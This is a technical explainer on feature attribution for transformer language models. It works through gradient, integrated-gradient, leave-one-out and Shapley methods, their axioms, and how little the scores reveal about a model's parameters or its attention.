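# Feature attribution in transformers and what it reveals about a model's parameters

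## Explaining an output after the fact, and what transparent parameters would mean

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of a trained machine-learning model. Each method takes one output the model has already produced and scores how much each part of the input contributed to it. Some also score parts inside the model. For language models, the input parts are words or fragments of words. These models are nearly always transformers, the neural network design behind GPT and Llama.

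*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". If the model has learned English grammar, an attribution should give a high score to "report", the singular subject, and a lower score to "Impressionists", the plural noun right before the verb. These scores concern a single output, but the model uses the same parameters, or weights, for every sentence. These are the millions or billions of numbers set during training. How much the scores can teach a person about those numbers is a harder question, and the answer depends on what it means for a parameter to be "transparent".

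### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Suppose it produces five here, one per word (a real tokenizer might split "Impressionists"). The model has an embedding matrix $W_E$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the five matching rows. Each row is a vector of a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every later block adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream at any depth is just the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

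A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). Modern models normalize the stream before it enters either block:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)=\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift that the model applies entry by entry. Llama 2 uses a simpler version that does not subtract the mean.

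Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the normalized stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i=x_iW_Q,\qquad k_i=x_iW_K,\qquad v_i=x_iW_V$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive fractions that add up to one:

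$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Only positions up to $i$ take part, because the model writes from left to right. Say that at the last position the scaled scores for the five tokens come out as 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1. Softmax then gives "report" 56% of the attention, "Impressionists" 21%, and the other three words about 8% each. The head mixes the five value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at the last position. A head with this pattern could bring the fact that the subject is singular to the place where the model has to produce a verb.

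The MLP block works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The non-linear function $g$ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $g(xW_{\text{in}})$ is the output of one neuron. The neuron's column in $W_{\text{in}}$ detects a pattern, and its row in $W_{\text{out}}$ is a vector that the block adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

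After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "has" has the highest logit, it is the likeliest next token. (This sketch leaves out bias terms, the encoding of word order and a final normalization.)

The matrices written with a $W$, together with $\gamma$ and $\beta$, are parameters, which stay the same for every input. The streams, queries, keys, values, neuron outputs and logits are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. Most of the literature calls the fractions $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they are also activations, so a picture of them does not show the model's parameters.

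### The computation graph and the backward pass

The software that runs a network can keep a record of every operation and of which result fed which operation. This record is the computation graph. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, explain its use with a function small enough to do by hand:

$$y=\ln(x_1)+x_1x_2-\sin(x_2),\qquad x_1=2,\; x_2=5$$

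The forward run computes $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the product 10 and $\sin 5=-0.959$, and combines them into $y=11.652$. The backward pass starts at the output with the derivative of $y$ with respect to itself, which is 1. It then works back through the graph, multiplying by the derivative of each operation and adding the results where paths meet. The input $x_2$ affects $y$ along two paths. The path through the product contributes $x_1=2$ and the path through the sine contributes $-\cos 5=-0.284$, so the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_2$ is their sum, 1.716. The same backward pass gives a derivative of $5+\tfrac12=5.5$ for $x_1$.

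One sweep therefore yields the derivatives for all inputs, which makes the method practical. Nudging each input in turn and rerunning the function would take at least one extra run per input. With the backward pass, computing the full gradient typically takes two to three times as many operations as the function itself, and always less than six times as many, regardless of the number of inputs. However, it needs more memory, because the software has to store the intermediate results.

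A network is the same thing on a larger scale. Take one step inside it, a sum $h=\sum_i x_iw_i$ of activations $x_i$ times weights $w_i$, and let $\delta$ be the sensitivity of some logit $y$ to $h$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}=w_i\,\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}=x_i\,\delta$$

Training adjusts each weight using the derivative of an error measure, rather than of the logit, with respect to that weight. Gradient-based attribution mostly uses derivatives with respect to the activations and carries them back to the token embeddings. The weights are factors in the resulting score, but the backward pass multiplies and sums them together, so individual weights can't be recovered from it. When the incoming activation $x_i$ is zero, the gradient with respect to the weight $w_i$ is also zero, however large the weight is.

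The graph is also specific to one run. A different sentence produces a graph with the same weights but different activations, and therefore different derivatives. Some attribution methods use the gradients as they are, some replace the derivatives with other rules for passing credit backward, and others ignore the graph, delete a token and run the model again.

### Post-hoc explanation and transparency

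All of these methods explain an output that a trained model has already produced. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called such explanations post-hoc and contrasted them with transparency, a person's understanding of how the model itself works. He divided transparency into three forms.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model and requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but the time people would tolerate varies by only a few orders of magnitude, and he points out that very deep decision trees and very large linear models fail the test too. Transformers are far too large to pass it. Even the one that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which is small by current standards, has four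 layers and 67 million parameters.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks.

*Decomposability* is the form of transparency that concerns weights. It requires that "each input, parameter, and calculation" have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might represent all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly a feature is linked to the label. Lipton warned against taking even linear weights at face value. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. So a parameter can look easy to interpret and still mislead, because its meaning depends on the rest of the model.

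Lipton argued that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they often don't show how a model works. Attribution is a type of what he called local explanation. His example was the saliency map, which uses the gradient to highlight the parts of an image that would most affect the output if changed. He cautioned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He also worried that people might, deliberately or not, tune explanations to be plausible rather than true.

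Later papers have kept Lipton's classification. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranged the three forms of transparency as levels, so a simulatable model also counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026), which introduces a new method for transformers, still classes attribution as post-hoc. But Lipton himself said the division is not absolute. He noted that some post-hoc techniques try to uncover the significance of particular parameters, an aim he counted as transparency.

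### Four grades of parameter transparency

Neither "parameter transparency" nor the broader term "interpretability" has a settled definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as "ill-defined", ten years after Lipton made the same complaint. People also use "transparent" to mean very different things. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 102*, a general-purpose model with a free and open-source licence counts as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. *Recital 104* adds that providers of such models should be exempt from some transparency duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. In the philosophy of science, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) grants that anyone can inspect a trained network's weights, but calls this a "numerically trivial" sense of transparency because nobody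 can survey them all.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019), among others, treats transparency as a matter of degree, which seems sensible for parameters. Four grades are enough for most purposes: access, dependence, location and role. These are working labels, not established terms. One weight can illustrate all four. It sits at row 690, column 1203 of one block's $W_{\text{in}}$ in a small transformer trained on Python code, with about 99% of its weights forced to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined this transformer in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

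*Access* means that a person can read the weights. Anyone with the model file can print that entry and see a number.

An explanation has *dependence* if it changes when the model's weights change. Suppose someone scores the tokens in a line of Python, replaces all the model's weights with random numbers, and gets the same scores again. The scores may reflect something about the line of code, but nothing that the model learned. This has happened with real methods, and Ferrando and colleagues list insensitivity to changes in the model among the known limitations of popular attribution techniques. An explanation can have dependence even if the person producing it has no access to the weights. For example, a user can delete words from a prompt to a closed commercial model and watch the answer change, and the result depends on weights that the user will never see.

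An explanation reaches *location* when it shows which weights mattered for an output. For example, a researcher could set each weight in the Python model to zero in turn and record which changes disturb the prediction at an `import` statement. The entry at row 690 would be among the weights identified. This is useful because networks appear not to use all their parameters on every input. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a weight can go unused because the activations have no component in the direction it responds to, or because it feeds a ReLU neuron whose output is zero. A high score for the word "report" does not reach location because it identifies a word rather than a weight.

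*Role* is what a weight does across inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model propose a rule for the entry at row 690, that it matters when the current token is `import` or `from`. In their test, keeping the weight only at those tokens prevented all the damage that removing it everywhere did to the model's predictions, and keeping it only at the other tokens prevented none. That is a strong result for a single number, although, as they say, it establishes when the weight matters and leaves open what it computes. The direct path that Elhage and colleagues describe does show what a whole group of weights computes. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a table of how much each current token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Such a table can help the model predict "Obama" after "Barack", and a person can look up the entry.

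### Why publishing the weights gives only access

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. With these, anyone can build the computation graph and run a backward pass. Some interpretability research needs the parameters themselves, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an online interface does not supply them. Publishing a model makes it possible to pursue the higher grades of transparency but does not achieve them, for fairly deep reasons.

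In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares parameters to a compiled program and activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so a reader who understands neither activation cannot understand the weight. The model file does not include labels for what the activations represent. Olah adds that many neurons do not stand for any single thing, so a reader cannot make sense of the weights just by labeling each neuron.

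The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Ferrando and colleagues give the simplest case, a network $f(x)=xW_1W_2$ with nothing between the two matrices. Put a rotation $O$ and its inverse in the middle:

$$xW_1W_2=x\,(W_1O)(O^{-1}W_2)$$

The network on the right can have different numbers throughout both matrices and still give exactly the same output for every input. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution can distinguish two such networks. Elhage and colleagues note that, ignoring normalization, one can also rotate every matrix that interacts with the residual stream without changing the model's behavior. A non-linear function such as the ReLU removes this freedom to rotate for the neurons inside an MLP, which is one reason researchers often start with those neurons.

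Even someone who takes the parameters as given has to decide what to explain, and Bushnaq and colleagues observe that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. They wrote in April 2026 that the field had made little progress in understanding how parameters carry out their computations. Counts by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim support this. In the Python model, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a short description that held up reliably on new text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with publicly downloadable weights, the figure was 0.4%. Both are lower bounds, because the descriptions had to be simple rules about nearby tokens, and a weight with a subtler function would have failed the test.

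## Scoring inputs by gradients and by removal

Weights are hard to read directly, so most attempts to explain an output start from the input. The best-known methods score each part of the input by its gradient, by removing it, or by a mixture of both. These scores often conflict, even for a function with only two inputs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement to five choices, which users rarely see:

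- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which baseline to compare the input with
- which path to take from the baseline to the input
- which altered inputs count as close to the original
- which rule passes credit backward from one layer to the next

They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The choice of backward rule matters for methods that work through the network layer by layer, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Gradients, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values don't need a backward rule because they treat the network as a function that turns an input into a number.

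### The formulas

Let $f(x)$ be the score to explain, for instance the logit for "has", and let $x_i$ be one feature of the input. The simplest attribution is the gradient:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient with respect to feature $i$ measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's weight. Computing it requires no baseline or path.

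A large weight matters little if the feature itself is close to zero, so people who debug linear models usually look at the product of the two. Gradient times input carries this habit over to networks:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Both formulas use the slope at a single point. But a network's output can rise steeply and then level off, and from there on the slope is zero, even though the feature caused the rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got around this by adding up the slopes on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line between the two:

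$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The model receives the baseline at $\alpha=0$ and the real input at $\alpha=1$. In practice, the software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by $x_i-x_i'$. With a zero baseline and a single step, this is gradient times input.

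Leave-one-out needs no derivatives at all. It sets feature $i$ to its baseline value, keeps the other features, and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The weakness of leave-one-out is that it tests each feature only with all the others in place. If two words carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. Shapley values avoid this by testing each feature in every possible company. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players, and here the features are the players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ features,

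$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the amount that feature $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. So a Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds when the features arrive one by one in random order. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates these values.

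The formula leaves open what $v(S)$ means, since a network can't run on part of an input. One option is to give the absent features fixed baseline values. Another is to average the network's output over values that are likely given the present features. According to Sarpong and Commey, averaging over baseline values agrees with this second option only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not.

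### One function, five sets of scores

A small example makes the differences concrete. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

at the input $(1,\,0.5)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$. A network with a single ReLU can compute this function as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there is a rise of 1 to explain.

At the input, $x_1+x_2=1.5$, which is past the point where the function levels off. The gradient is therefore $(0,0)$, and so is gradient times input.

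For leave-one-out, removing $x_1$ leaves $f(0,\,0.5)=0.5$, a loss of 0.5. Removing $x_2$ leaves $f(1,0)=1$, no loss at all. The scores are $(0.5,\,0)$.

For integrated gradients, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(\alpha,\,0.5\alpha)$, whose coordinates sum to $1.5\alpha$. Both slopes are 1 until this sum reaches 1, at $\alpha=2/3$, and zero afterwards, so the average slope is $2/3$ for both features. Multiplying by the distances 1 and 0.5 gives about $(0.67,\,0.33)$. Approximating the average with ten steps along the line gives scores that total 0.9, and twenty steps give 0.975.

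Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 1 and $x_2$ contributes nothing. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes 0.5 and $x_1$ contributes the other 0.5. The averages are $(0.75,\,0.25)$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | The question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | What would a tiny change to this feature do? |
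| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 | What would the feature contribute if the slope here held all the way from zero? |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | What would the output lose if only this feature went missing? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | How much of the rise is due to this feature if all features grow from the baseline in proportion? |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | How much does this feature add on average if features arrive in random order? |

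All of these answers are correct. Leave-one-out is the right test for whether $x_2$ can be safely deleted, and it shows that deletion is safe. But this doesn't mean $x_2$ has no effect, because $x_2$ alone takes the output halfway.

The scores are also a poor guide to the weights. Both inputs have the same weight, $-1$, inside the ReLU. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ only because the inputs have different values.

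Changing the baseline can reverse a result even when the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients split the credit equally. With the baseline $(1,0)$, all of it goes to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Their practical rule from such cases is that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path and a definition of absence.

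### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of could not separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the data. Instead, they used axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have.

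Completeness requires the scores to account for the whole difference from the baseline:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Integrated gradients have this property because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in output. Shapley values have it because the features' contributions sum to the same total whatever order the features are added in. Gradient times input has it, with a zero baseline, only when the model is linear. Leave-one-out scores can sum to less or more than the total. In the example above, they summed to only half of the change. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, they sum to twice the change, because removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0 and so both features get a score of 1.

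The first of the sensitivity axiom's two parts requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradients can violate this requirement. In Sundararajan and colleagues' counterexample, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 but the slope at the input is zero. Any complete method satisfies the requirement, since the one changed feature has to account for the whole difference in output. Leave-one-out satisfies it too, but the axiom doesn't cover features that can substitute for each other. For $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, leave-one-out gives both features a score of zero, although together they produced the entire output.

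Second, a feature that doesn't affect the function's output must get a score of zero. All five methods meet this condition as long as absent features take fixed baseline values. Shapley values can violate it if they instead fill in values that are likely given the features present. If the output depends only on $x_1$ but $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, then learning $x_2$ changes the expected output, so $x_2$ gets some of the credit.

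Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different they are inside. All five methods have this property, because their formulas refer only to the function $f$ and never to the layers that compute it. Methods that pass credit through the layers can lack it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

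The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the first ReLU, and they always give the same output. At $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients are $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ for both. LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, give different scores for the two networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim that LRP and DeepLIFT are not invariant, while Sarpong and Commey say their invariance depends on the rules and the architecture. An invariant method cannot distinguish two sets of weights that compute the same function, which is attractive for explaining what a model does but a drawback for anyone interested in its parameters.

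The axioms don't determine which method is best. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three but can give different results. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, acknowledge that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

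### From embedding entries to tokens

In these formulas a feature is a single number, but a token enters a transformer as a vector. Tokens are discrete, so gradient methods can't differentiate with respect to the token itself and use the entries of its embedding instead. This gives hundreds or thousands of scores per token, which the method must then reduce to one.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the natural step is to add them up. If $e_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of token $i$'s embedding, then gradient times input becomes

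$$\phi_i=\sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

Adding up integrated gradients in this way preserves completeness, because the total over tokens still equals the total over all entries. The plain gradient has no equally natural summary. Suppose a token has the embedding $(2,-1)$ and the gradient $(0.5,\,1)$. Gradient times input, summed over the entries, gives $1-1=0$. The mean of the gradient is 0.75, the sum of its absolute values is 1.5, and its length is about 1.12. The last two are never negative, so they can't show whether a token counted for or against the output.

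*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) shows this with a sentiment classifier. All the methods tried marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but of the four gradient-based scores, only gradient times input gave it a negative sign. Removal methods avoid the problem because they take out the whole token at once.

Text also needs a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input for a text model. Removal methods have a similar problem because a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero baseline to examine a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The scores highlighted sensible cues,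 such as "how many" for a number, but also showed that the model was using the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### What each method costs

| Method | Complete | Sensitive (first part) | Implementation invariant | Passes for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | only if linear | only if linear | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
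| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | usually 20–300 of each |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | $n+1$ forward |
| Shapley values, exact | yes | yes | yes | $2^n$ forward |

For the five tokens of "A report about the Impressionists", leave-one-out takes 6 forward passes and exact Shapley values take 32. For twenty tokens, they take 21 and about a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at around twenty tokens. Beyond that, SHAP and similar tools sample sets or orders of features, which adds random error. The number of passes for integrated gradients doesn't grow this way with text length, but the method can need more steps when the function is very uneven. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 steps for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the right total and taking more steps if they don't.

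Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, timed several methods on text classifiers. A gradient took about 0.01 seconds, integrated gradients 0.02 seconds, and SHAP with 5,000 samples 11.6 seconds.

### Additive scores and attention

A list of token scores suggests that each word carries a fixed amount of evidence and that the model adds these amounts up. Some methods are built on this assumption. LIME, for example, deletes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. With other methods, readers make the assumption themselves when they see a score of 0.3 and expect the output to fall by 0.3 if they remove the token.

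Leemann and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer cannot compute a sum of this kind. They consider a classifier with two classes whose output $F$ is the log odds of one class over the other. An additive model would have the form

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t_i)$ is the weight of token $t_i$ at position $i$. The only additive models within the transformer's reach are constant ones and ones that depend on the first token alone.

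The proof uses a text that repeats one word, say "perfect", $k$ times. All the copies have the same embedding, so a head computes the same value vector $v$ for each. The attention scores are also equal, and softmax gives every copy a fraction $1/k$. The head's output is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac1k\,v=v$$

which does not depend on $k$. The residual stream also starts out the same at every position. So the layer produces the same vector for one copy or for fifty, the next layer is in the same situation, and the final output never changes. An additive model that gives "perfect" a nonzero weight in the second position would have to change its output when the second copy appears.

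The proof makes two simplifications that matter here. It leaves out the encoding of word order, and it treats the special token that BERT-style models place at the start of a text as an ordinary token. If that token differs from the rest and all the attention scores are equal, its share of the attention is $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks as the text grows, so a real model could detect the length of the text. Leemann and colleagues reply that the MLP would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that there are vastly more sequences than the network could store answers for. Their argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because an additive rule is much simpler than an arbitrary table of answers.

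The experiments are better evidence for real models. Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial reviews made from ten words, each with a fixed weight, so the true rule was additive. They then tested the models on the word "perfect" repeated more and more times. The outputs stayed almost constant, whatever the number of layers, while a small ReLU network learned the rule fairly well. This is a harsh test, because long runs of one word hardly ever occurred in training. But a linear model also fitted the outputs of a two-layer BERT badly on ordinary sequences, with nearly three times the squared error of the alternative they propose.

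The alternative is SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log odds model. It gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j\exp(s(t_j))}$$

A token's value is the output it would produce on its own, and its importance determines how much it counts alongside other tokens. In one movie review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. Scores from a four-layer BERT show why averaging suits transformers better than adding. The model scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at $-2.6$, "worst worst" at $-2.5$, and "worst perfect" at 0.0. For "worst perfect", SLALOM with equal importances predicts the average of 2.5 and $-2.6$, which is $-0.05$. An additive model that fits the single and repeated words has to give the second position almost no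 weight, so for a mixed pair it predicts roughly the first word's score.

On real reviews, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens and used each method to predict the change in output. The more accurate of SLALOM's two fitting procedures had up to 70% less squared error than LRP, the next best method. They don't recommend SLALOM for models that are linear, and it doesn't capture the meaning of phrases. They rank tokens by combining the two numbers into a single score, $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$, which needs care because it drops the $F$ from the exact slope for token $i$, $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i)-F)$. If a text consists only of copies of "perfect", removing one doesn't change the output and the exact slope is zero, but every copy gets a positive score.

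Despite these results, ordinary attributions such as integrated gradients and Shapley values still add up to the output they explain, for a transformer as for any other function. But the results undermine using the scores to predict the effect of removing an input. Such predictions can fail even without attention. In the two-input example, integrated gradients give $x_1$ a score of 0.67, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.5. SLALOM predicts better because its formula resembles attention. However, its numbers come from querying the model rather than reading the weights, and an importance $s$ is not the attention fraction of any particular head.

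### What complete and linear scores leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined what a user can infer from a feature's score about how the model would behave if that feature changed somewhat. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. The paper's main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

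The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously in an interval around its present value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that interval. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that have the behavior in question inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Suppose a user then tries to tell two behaviors apart, such as rising and falling, using only the attribution. Call the chance of correctly recognizing the first behavior $p$ and the chance of correctly recognizing the second $q$, each for the least favorable model in the class. The theorem states that

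$$p+q\le 1$$

and a coin flip already achieves 1.

In a model with one feature, completeness forces the score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, so nothing else about the model affects it. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model is the straight line $f(x)=x$. Another rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 2 at $x=0.5$, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Both get a score of 1, but increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any score is compatible with any behavior near the input, because the output can change by whatever amount is needed between the baseline and that region. So a positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that small changes to the feature leave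 the output unchanged.

This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

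They did not test transformers, and the theorem fits text only loosely. It applies to an embedding entry that could vary continuously, but users usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. The feature then has only two states, one of which is the baseline, so the first assumption fails. Scores can still mislead about deletions, but this happens because words interact, as in the two-input example.

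The theorem limits what people can infer from scores that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients are both complete and linear. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements, but for rankings of strongly correlated features.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what still works. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behavior. If the question concerns a small enough change, the gradient answers it perfectly, and in the one-feature example it distinguishes the two models, whose slopes are 1 and $-2$. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and a user wants to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move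 the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials give a better than 90% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features that may change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 trials. A user who already has a particular prompt edit in mind needs only one more forward pass to see its effect.

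## Tracing an output back through attention

Rerunning a model on an edited prompt shows whether a word mattered, but not how its influence reached the output. In a transformer, a word can influence other positions only through attention, so the attention fractions $a_{ij}$ are the obvious place to look. But if the last position gives "report" 56% of its attention, as in the earlier example, that does not necessarily mean "report" is 56% of the reason for "has".

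### Attention weights as explanations

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their models were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers. The recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and the attention layer averaged these vectors for the prediction. This makes attention easier to interpret in one respect, because there is only one set of fractions to read. However, the recurrent network has already mixed information between words before the attention layer is applied.

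"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance. The paper ranks the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compares the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.11 for one class of newsgroup posts to 0.50 for one class of hospital records, and was about 0.35 for movie reviews. The correlations with leave-one-out were mostly a little lower.

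Jain and Wallace also expected a different pattern of attention to produce a different prediction. When they shuffled the fractions at random, the output often hardly changed, even where the model had concentrated its attention on a few words. They then searched for fractions that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01. One model attended strongly to "waste" in a negative movie review and gave it a score of 0.01. The score stayed the same when the attention was moved to "was". They argued that the two words can't both be responsible. The main exception was a model that detected diabetes from discharge summaries. Moving its attention did change the output for patients it classed as diabetic, probably because a single word such as "diabetic" is nearly enough to determine the classification.

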